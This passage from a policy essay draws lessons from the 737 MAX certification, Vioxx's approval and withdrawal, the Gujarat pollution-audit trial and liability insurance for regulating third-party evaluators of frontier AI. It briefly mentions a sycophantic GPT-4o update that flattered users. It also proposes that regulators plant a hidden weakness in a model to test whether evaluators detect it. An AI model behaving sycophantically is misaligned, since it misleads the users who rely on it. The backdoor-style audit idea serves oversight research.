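A clearance applies only to the version assessed, so someone has to decide when a change requires a new assessment. The FAA relied largely on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS. Boeing had a strong commercial incentive to keep the list short because it wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the new aircraft without simulator training.

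The FAA's rules also left the angle-of-attack sensors out of the required examination. For a new version of an old aircraft, Boeing had to examine the changes and anything those changes affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS relied on their readings, so a false reading could now push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine the parts that affect a change. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it gave a model control of a payment system and retested the model but not the old fraud detector that supplied its information.

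Small changes can add up as well. Suppose a contract requires a new evaluation whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 10%. Ten updates of 9% each would multiply the score by 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, without triggering one. The contract should therefore compare each update with the version the evaluator last tested, not with the previous update.

Developers may change a model like GPT-4o several times a year, so an evaluator cannot repeat all its work after every update. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could log every change and the evaluator could decide which ones matter, using criteria they had agreed on in advance. The criteria could include higher limits on what a system may do, the removal of a safeguard and use in new conditions. The MCAS redesign would have met all three, because it raised the stabilizer limit, dropped the G-force condition and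 extended the system to low speeds. The federal FRONTIER Act would also create duties to reassess AI models.

Such a log would make it easier to assign responsibility for an incident. If the developer had changed the model without telling the evaluator, the developer would normally be at fault. If the evaluator had known about a major change and not revisited its conclusion, it would share the blame. The FAA's case fell between these two, because its test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign but the engineers who could have acted on it did not.

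### The FAA as a model for AI

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that governments model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the essay in which he compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wants the authorities to have the power to block or reverse a release.

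Aviation's safety record supports him. When the international panel reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one passenger had died on an American airline in more than a decade. The FAA also kept the 737 MAX grounded until Boeing had changed it. Public investigations established what went wrong in far more detail than outsiders usually get about an AI incident.

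Amodei's proposal would avoid one of the FAA's main weaknesses, because the testers would not be the developer's employees. Anthropic's accompanying framework would leave them largely free to publish their concerns. But they would still depend on the developer to tell them what had changed. A regulator would also struggle, as the FAA did at Boeing, to hire enough experts to supervise them, since AI companies compete for the same people.

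AI is harder to certify than an aircraft in other ways. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 and waited almost five years for approval, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Engineers can often work out which parts of an aircraft a change might affect, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, but a regulator may not be able to recall an AI model at all if the developer has published its weights.

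## Vioxx and the limits of testing before approval

Unlike Boeing, which never gave most of the FAA's engineers a full account of MCAS, the drug company Merck told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a theoretical danger of its painkiller Vioxx. But Merck's trials before approval were too small and too short to show whether the danger was real. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by blood clots.

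### What the approval trials could show

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx belonged to a new class, the COX-2 inhibitors, which Merck and other companies designed to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach. But there was reason to worry about its effect on the heart. Unlike aspirin, Vioxx does not stop platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, from clumping together. By April 1998, as the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) told the Senate Finance Committee, Merck's scientists also had evidence that Vioxx reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that keeps platelets apart. Merck included this evidence in its application to the FDA.

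The FDA's medical officer reviewed 58 studies with 5,771 patients, 3,629 of whom took Vioxx. Only 752 had taken one of the usual daily doses for more than a year. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx (0.74%) had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo (0.24%). The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but there were only 13 events. If Vioxx had no effect, one or none of the 13 would still fall in the placebo group by chance about 23% of the time.

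Merck counted differently in its briefing for a later FDA hearing, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005). It pooled six trials and found 2.7 serious clotting events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 2.6 on placebo. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year. The 95% confidence interval ran from about a third of the placebo risk to more than three times that risk. The original data "did not show an increased risk", as Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the FDA's drug approval office, told the Senate, but they could not rule out a large one. Similarly, a test that finds no failures in an AI model cannot rule out rare ones.

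The medical officer recognized this before approval, writing that "a larger database will be needed" to settle the question. Yet in its approval letter, the FDA (1999) did not require a follow-up study of Vioxx's effects on the heart. The agency concluded that Merck had shown the drug to be safe and effective for three uses (osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain) if doctors followed the label. It also told Merck not to advertise any safety advantage beyond what the studies had demonstrated.

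Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, says the FDA had stronger evidence because a Merck trial conducted before approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of a heart attack. In Psaty's account, however, the FDA's reviewer discussed that trial in 2001. The rest of the evidence gave the agency good reason to demand a heart study in May 1999, but it was not good evidence that Vioxx caused heart attacks.

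### VIGOR and APPROVe

Two larger trials supplied that evidence.

| Trials | Patients | Average length | Comparison | Vioxx group against comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval trials with a placebo | 2,964 | About 12 weeks | Placebo | 14 and 4 serious clotting events; 2.7 and 2.6 per 100 patient-years |
| Approval trials with another painkiller | 4,921 | About 6 months | Ibuprofen, diclofenac or nabumetone | 34 and 16 serious clotting events; 2.1 and 2.3 per 100 patient-years |
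| VIGOR | 8,076 | 8 months | Naproxen | 20 and 4 heart attacks; 0.74 and 0.15 per 100 patient-years |
| APPROVe | 2,586 | About 2.5 years | Placebo | 46 and 26 confirmed clotting events; 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years |

Merck started the VIGOR trial in January 1999 to find out whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused about half as many, but patients taking it had five times as many heart attacks. Psaty calculates that if 1,000 patients took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, they would have 24 fewer stomach events and six more heart attacks. Stomach events are usually treatable, whereas about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal.

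VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have suffered without pain relief. Merck could therefore argue that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx was harmless. For naproxen to explain the whole difference, it would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, but Merck's scientists had estimated in 1996 that aspirin prevents 25–30%. A better argument for Merck was that patients took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, so the trial did not settle the risk at ordinary doses.

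*Expression of Concern*, by *New England Journal of Medicine* editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), found that the journal's article on VIGOR had left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. At least two of the article's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Leaving them out lowered the reported relative risk from 5 to 4.25 and made the danger look confined to patients who already needed aspirin for their hearts. The FDA had the full figures and published them in 2001, so the omission misled doctors more than it misled the regulator.

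The APPROVe trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent polyps in the bowel. Its participants did not need long-term painkillers, so Merck could ethically give half of them a placebo. The other half took 25 mg of Vioxx a day, an ordinary dose. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports a relative risk of 1.92 for cardiovascular events, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug. MDedge later reported that after at least another year of follow-up, the totals had risen to 76 events in the Vioxx group and 46 in the placebo group.

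Vioxx's approval trials may have missed its cardiovascular risk mainly because they had so few patients and events. Bresalier and colleagues found that the added risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. If that were right, even a large one-year trial would have missed it. But *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which pooled 18 trials, found little sign that the risk depended on a trial's length.

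### What the FDA could have acted on

According to the same pooled analysis, the evidence was already strong by the end of 2000. Trials by then had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk of a heart attack with Vioxx was 2.3 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The analysis concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years before it did.

A later analysis used only comparisons with placebo and found a smaller increase of 35% by June 2001, on the edge of statistical significance. Merck said the methods were flawed, and MDedge noted that all the authors were or had been consultants for people suing the company. They also had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which drug and side effect to examine, although the FDA knew this too after VIGOR.

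The FDA reviewed VIGOR publicly in February 2001, and its medical officer concluded that Vioxx carried a higher risk of heart attacks than naproxen. That September, the agency's advertising division called Merck's claim of a favourable heart safety profile "simply incomprehensible". The new label appeared in April 2002, 14 months after the review. It listed the heart risk under "Precautions" rather than in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. Graham says the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

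Merck was also promoting the drug heavily. When the former Olympic skater Dorothy Hamill enthusiastically praised Vioxx on *Larry King Live*, she was following a Merck script that didn't mention heart attacks (Berman, 2021).

Kweder defended the delay. Studies of patients' medical records disagreed, and a trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no increase in risk after 14 months. She said the long-term placebo trials already under way offered the best chance of an answer, and that the FDA had made sure they monitored patients for heart problems. *Failing the Public Health* argues that the agency could have ordered a trial designed to measure heart risk and never did. That overstates the FDA's formal powers at the time. The agency could negotiate over studies and labels or begin withdrawing approval, but it had no general power to order a new trial of a drug already on sale. It could still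 have publicly demanded one, and Merck would have found that demand hard to refuse.

Graham, who worked in the FDA's drug safety office, blamed the agency's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so acting could mean admitting a mistake. Graham's office could only try to persuade the approving office. He also objected to requiring 95% confidence that a drug causes harm. That standard protects patients from useless drugs when it is used to test whether a drug works, but he argued that using it for harm leaves dangerous drugs on sale.

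He says managers pressed him in August 2004 to soften his conclusion that nobody should take high-dose Vioxx. Kweder says colleagues raised scientific questions and that he revised the conclusion voluntarily. The agency came to agree that there was a danger. Jenkins and Seligman, two of its senior officials, concluded in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that all three approved COX-2 inhibitors increased the risk of serious heart and circulatory problems compared with placebo.

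### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham first estimated that Vioxx might have contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). He told the Senate that this figure was extremely conservative. Applying the risks from the VIGOR and APPROVe trials, he put the number at 88,000 to 139,000 and thought 30–40% of those people had probably died.

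Steven Galson, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, called Graham's figures "junk science" (KFF Health News, *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*). Merck's chief executive, Ray Gilmartin, said the available data did not allow any estimate (Pink Sheet, *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*).

The estimates vary because they multiply several uncertain numbers:

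extra cases = patient-years of use × normal yearly risk × (relative risk − 1)

If people used Vioxx for 5 million patient-years and it raised their risk of a heart attack by half, it caused 3,750 extra heart attacks, based on the rate of 0.15 per 100 patient-years among VIGOR's naproxen patients. But VIGOR excluded many people with heart disease. Psaty cites a study of ordinary naproxen users with a rate of 1.16, which gives 29,000 extra heart attacks. At that rate, the number would be 58,000 if Vioxx doubled the risk. Galson had grounds to question Graham's precision, but such uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range, and Gilmartin did not give a range at all.

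Identifying which individuals Vioxx had harmed was even harder. The relative risk in APPROVe was 1.92, which means about 48% of the clotting events among Vioxx users were extra cases (0.92 ÷ 1.92) and the rest would have happened anyway. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. In *Merck v. Garza* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court threw out a jury's award because the family lacked reliable studies showing that Vioxx at least doubled the risk at a similar dose and length of use. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted scam could face the same difficulty, because people also fall for scams that don't involve AI.

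### What Merck paid and what the FDA faced

Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, without admitting fault. Claimants had to document a heart attack or stroke and show that they had received at least 30 pills and had probably taken Vioxx in the 14 days before the heart attack or stroke. These rules let Merck and the claimants' lawyers avoid arguing about causation in each case. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay another $950 million to the US government and several states, and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

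The FDA paid nothing toward these settlements. Its officials had to defend their decisions at congressional hearings, and the agency asked the Institute of Medicine to study its drug safety system. It also promised a formal procedure for staff who disagreed with a decision. Congress gave it new duties and powers in 2007.

### When patients can sue a drug regulator

A Vioxx patient who sued the FDA would have faced the discretionary function exception, which also protects the FAA. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained when the exception does not apply. In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral polio vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family sued the government, and the Court unanimously let the case continue.

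The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. The court held that officials had no discretion to skip that step, so the exception did not protect them. The family also alleged that the FDA had a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed, yet had released a batch that did not meet the standards. If that policy left officials no choice, the exception did not cover the release either. But if officials had received the data and misjudged the vaccine, the exception might protect them, depending on whether their judgement involved policy.

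The Vioxx approval looks like a protected judgement, because the FDA had to use Merck's data to weigh a probable benefit for the stomach against an uncertain risk to the heart. To get around the exception, a patient would have had to show that the agency broke a specific rule and that this led to the heart attack.

A law on AI testing could create such rules deliberately. If it barred an agency from clearing a model before receiving biological weapons test results, a victim could sue when the agency cleared one without them. If it required only that the agency make sure models were reasonably safe, the victim would probably lose. Regulators who write their own rules therefore have a reason to keep them vague, so lawmakers may need to write the most important ones themselves.

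### How often approved drugs turn out to have problems

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how common such surprises are. They followed 222 new treatments for a median of 11.7 years. Seventy-one of them (32%) had at least one safety event after approval, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Half of the affected treatments had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

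A miss is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. If each approval has an independent 32% chance of a later safety event, a reviewer who approves ten drugs has a 98% chance of at least one event. Even careful reviewers will have several over a career. A new warning may also mean the FDA's monitoring is working. Withdrawals are a more serious sign, but only three of the 222 treatments were withdrawn.

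Better reviews might have prevented trouble with some of the 71, so the base rate does not show that every review was good. Downing and colleagues found that safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline as among other drugs. Deadline pressure may have led to worse reviews, although drugs with difficult data might also take longer to review. Comparisons across many approvals can reveal a weakness that nobody could prove from a single case. Making such comparisons for AI evaluators would require a register of which models they assessed and what happened later, including the models that caused no trouble.

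### Blame for approval and blame for delay

*Reputation and Power* (2010), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, explains the FDA's behaviour largely through its reputation. The agency's power depends on Congress, doctors, drug companies and patients believing that it is competent and protects the public. Much of that reputation came from the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, declined to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. Graham told the Senate that between 5,000 and 10,000 children overseas were born with defects related to the drug. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drug testing.

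Critics of the agency, including the economist Milton Friedman, have long argued that this history makes reviewers too cautious. When a reviewer approves a harmful drug, its victims can be identified and may testify in Congress, but when a reviewer delays a good drug, the families of patients who die waiting usually never learn that it could have saved them. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another trial, even when the delay will lead to more deaths than it prevents.

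But patients sometimes do notice delay. In the late 1980s AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency made experimental drugs available sooner. Drug companies also notice, because they lose sales with every month of delay, and a 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from them in return for meeting review deadlines. Vioxx got a six-month priority review. Concern for its reputation could also explain the agency's slowness after VIGOR. An agency that fears blame for a bad approval has reason to be careful before approving a drug, but afterwards it may be reluctant to conclude that the approval was a mistake.

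AI evaluators' incentives are almost the opposite of those of the cautious reviewer in Friedman's argument, because evaluators can lose access after a harsh report, while a danger they miss may never come to light. Making them liable for missed dangers would encourage caution, but an evaluator with the power to block a release could then become too cautious. A record of how long it delayed models that proved harmless would help the public judge both kinds of mistake.

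### What Congress built in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the FDA order a company to study a drug after approval when there are signs of a serious risk. The agency must first decide that reports and routine surveillance will not be enough, and it can order a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not answer the question. Companies that disobey face fines. Under these rules, the FDA could have approved Vioxx in 1999 and required the heart trial that its medical officer's comments suggested.

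The act also set a timetable for label changes. After the FDA notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose a change or object. The company and the agency then have about 30 days for discussions, after which the agency has 15 days to issue an order. A change like the one that took 14 months for Vioxx should now take less than three months.

Before the reforms, the FDA relied heavily on doctors, patients and companies to report side effects. Their reports work well for rare and striking injuries, such as sudden liver failure in a young person, but badly for heart attacks, because an older patient with arthritis might have one anyway, so the doctor has no reason to suspect the painkiller. Psaty told the Senate that the FDA's reporting system could not measure the heart risk of Vioxx.

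Congress therefore told the FDA to set up active surveillance, in which the agency looks for harm in medical records instead of waiting for reports, and set a target of covering 100 million patients by 2012. Graham's earlier study shows why the system had to be so large. He used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health organization with more than 6 million members in California, but only about 27,000 of the people he studied had received Vioxx. His risk estimate for the high dose depended on ten patients who had a heart attack or died suddenly from cardiac causes while taking it.

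The resulting system is called Sentinel. Insurers and health organizations keep their own records, run the same FDA-supplied analysis program on them, and return summary results. This protects patients' privacy, but the records often omit smoking and over-the-counter aspirin use, which can distort comparisons between drugs. The act also left the FDA in charge of both approving and monitoring drugs, although Graham had wanted these functions separated.

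### What surveillance of AI models would need

A similar system for AI would need data on how many people used each version of a model and for what. Incident reports alone would reveal dramatic failures like the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not a small increase in a common harm such as fraud or self-harm, just as drug reports did not reveal the heart attacks.

Investigators would also need to know what happened to users. Insurers' records show both a patient's prescription and a later heart attack. A chatbot's logs may show bad advice but rarely show whether anyone followed it. Investigators would have to link some logs to hospital, police or bank records, with strong privacy protection, or recruit volunteers who agreed to let researchers track what happened to them.

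AI developers could provide a comparison group more easily than Merck could, by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version of a model. Researchers could then run a trial like OpenAI's test of its sycophantic update, but for longer and measuring harm as well as popularity. Researchers would still have to work quickly, because a trial as long as VIGOR might not finish before the developer replaces the model.

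The insurers in Sentinel did not make the drugs they help monitor, whereas an AI developer holds the logs of its own product. An outside body would therefore need the right to search those logs itself and check that no records were missing. It would also need the power to order a study, a warning to users or a return to an earlier version. If the same body had cleared the model, a separate team within it should make these decisions, to avoid the conflict of interest that Graham described.

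The monitoring body should decide in advance how much evidence justifies each step. A moderate suspicion might be enough for a warning or a new study, while withdrawing a widely used model would require more. None of this would work well for models with published weights, because people can run them on their own computers without leaving logs that the developer or a regulator can search.

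## The Gujarat audit trial and the choice of who pays the auditor

At the FDA, the office that had approved Vioxx also had to decide whether the approval had been a mistake. An auditor whom the client chooses and pays has a more ordinary reason to avoid reporting bad news, because the client can hire somebody else. Andersen and TÜV SÜD both had valuable clients to lose, but we can't tell from one failure how much that affected an assessor's judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect with a randomized trial that changed how pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were chosen and paid.

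### How plants bought their audits

The High Court of Gujarat introduced audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with a high potential for pollution hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and it could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

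Judging by their prices, many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000.

### What the trial changed and found

The trial covered all 473 plants that qualified for these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 in the old one.

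In the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

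Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants in the old system, where the auditors did not expect this. The table gives the trial's estimates for all pollutants combined.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the repeat measurements | 44.3% | 38.5% |
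| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors in the old system therefore failed to report about two-thirds of the violations. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Auditors' errors under the old system looked deliberate. For fine particles in smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors had apparently made up figures that were legal but not suspiciously low. The new system reduced this clustering but did not end it.

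Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked in both systems at once. When the pool was paying, the same firm was less likely to report that a plant complied, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and capping a few extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

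The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. An honest report of a slight violation therefore carried little risk for the plant.

### Which changes mattered

The trial introduced random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks together, so it cannot show what any of them would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depended on one another. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. Checks would have been weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. Random assignment would have done little if the fee had not covered the cost of taking samples.

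The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus started a year later. When it began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The bonus probably had an effect of its own, but this is a comparison over time, and something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that the checks mattered too. Auditors who had recently had a repeat check at one of their plants in the old system reported more accurately at others.

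Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed price. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar those with links to the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees and repeat audits, which were both part of the successful Gujarat trial. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers who ran it warn that auditors might in time collude with the people checking them.

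### Repeating an AI evaluation

A pollution check has a fairly clear right answer, since two competent teams measuring the same chimney in the same month should get similar numbers. Results from testing a model for hacking ability might differ even between competent teams, because they depend on each team's prompts, tools and persistence. A regulator could still have a second team rerun the first team's tests on the same version of the model and compare the transcripts with the published conclusion. That would expose tests that the first team reported wrongly or never ran. The developer would have to keep the tested version available.

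Copying the bonus would be riskier. A limited AI audit might cost $450,000, and in Gujarat's proportions the least accurate evaluators would then earn $350,000 and the most accurate $525,000. But if both teams overlooked the same danger, their results would agree and the first team would earn the full amount. If the first team found something the second had missed, it might be paid less even though it was right.

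One remedy is to test evaluators on a problem whose answer the regulator already knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could train a hidden weakness into a model and give the model to several evaluators. Evaluators might be better at finding planted weaknesses than natural ones, but the regulator would at least learn which of them missed an obvious one.

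The regulator would also have to check more than a fifth of AI evaluators' work. At that rate, a Gujarat auditor who faked readings at ten plants had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the checks were independent. An AI evaluator that completed three evaluations a year would have only a 49% chance of a check that year.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI evaluations differ from Gujarat's audits in ways that could weaken the effect. Gujarat's auditors were inventing data, whereas the known weaknesses of AI evaluations are mostly short deadlines, limited access and loose wording. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year, while only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model for biological risk. AI evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues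 suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are that complex.

Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator had a record of punishing the worst plants. Better AI evaluations might change little if developers can ignore them, and Belfer Center researchers found few documented responses to serious warnings.

### The judgment-proof problem

Auditors in the Gujarat trial were paid for accuracy. Courts can instead make an evaluator pay for its mistakes, but only up to the value of its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Such a party has too little reason to be careful, because others bear any losses beyond its assets.

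In the earlier hospital example, $150,000 of extra tests would have cut the chance of a $40 million attack by one percentage point, an expected saving of $400,000. Suppose the evaluator has $5 million, including any insurance, and would be liable only for attacks that the tests would have prevented. The tests would then save the evaluator itself

0.01 × $5 million = $50,000

which is a third of what they cost. An evaluator that considered only its own money would skip them, and it would do the same if the possible loss were $40 billion. It would need at least $15 million at stake before the tests paid for themselves. Many evaluators would run the tests anyway because they want to prevent disasters, but then the threat of damages is not what makes them careful.

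Large developers can pay far more than evaluators, but a catastrophe could bankrupt them too. Governments often deal with this problem by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the effect of this requirement depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. If it can, it charges careless customers more, which gives them a reason to improve. If it can't, compulsory insurance makes matters worse, because customers pay the same premium however they behave and the insurer covers the damage. The requirement can also shut out people with few assets whose activity is worth allowing.

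### Compulsory insurance for developers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that frontier developers carry liability insurance as an alternative to licensed verifiers whom they choose and pay. Weil compares such verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

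Under the proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer would assess the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and could make safety measures a condition of the policy. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole developer. A new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or abilities beyond those already evaluated would trigger a new assessment. A developer whose models were hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums, which would give it a reason to open its systems to testers.

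The change would matter to evaluators because their client would lose money when they missed a danger. After an incident, an insurer might be more willing than a developer to sue a careless evaluator, because the insurer did not release the model. An insurer with several AI clients could also compare evaluators' results with later claims and build the kind of record the public lacks.

Supporters of licensed verifiers often cite Underwriters' Laboratories, whose label was on the fire extinguisher that injured Allen Hempstead. Weil answers that its history supports the case for insurance, because fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 when they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand real safety. But many of the people a frontier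 model might harm are not its customers, so Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars. Car insurers fund it, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the harm cars cause.

The proposal depends on developers being liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's advisers on AI policy that insurance was unlikely to work without liability. If the law protects a developer from claims, its insurer has little to pay and little reason to investigate.

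### Whether insurers can judge the risk

Nine months before Weil's essay appeared, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argued in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers would do little to make many kinds of AI system safer, although they might manage some risks well, such as crashes by self-driving cars. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, partly because more intrusive assessments might have driven customers to a competitor.

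This last point is a serious problem for Weil, because a developer would still choose its insurer much as a Gujarat plant chose its auditor. Weil answers that a lenient insurer would have to pay the resulting claims. That is convincing for common harms, such as bad advice from chatbots, where claims would arrive every year. But a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a decade, so an insurer could underprice that risk for ten years and still look successful.

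Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, replies that every new risk lacks a history of losses. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points out that insurers can test an AI system cheaply, which they could not do with a nuclear reactor. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s still estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. If each incident led to a $1 billion claim, the insurers' estimate would imply a yearly premium of $2.5 million per reactor before costs and profit, compared with $50,000 under the government's estimate.

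The nuclear example shows that insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster well, but not that they can do so for a product that changes every few months. Trout agrees that the pace of change is a real problem. Tests also show only what a model can do, not how many people will misuse it or how much damage they will cause. Trout argues that even crude premiums would discourage reckless expansion, because they would rise as a developer deployed more AI, but they would slow careful developers too.

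### Losses too large to insure

Insurance cover always has a limit. If a developer had $1 billion of insurance and caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer would lose no more than if the damage had been $1 billion. An insurer with unlimited obligations would go bankrupt and become judgment-proof itself. Schwarcz and Wolff add that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI catastrophe as costly as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

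There are several proposals for the losses above that limit:

- Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American reactor operators do, with government help beyond that.
- Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, in Weil's view, so that a developer pays for a risk while it is still solvent.
- Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together, because each would then have money at stake in the others' safety.
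- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up the money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurred.

The bonds would at least guarantee the money, up to the amount investors had put in. Weil would also require insurers to publish their risk assessments and would make them liable for false ones, because a premium reflects little of the danger beyond the policy's limit. Insurers would then face some of the same claims as evaluators.

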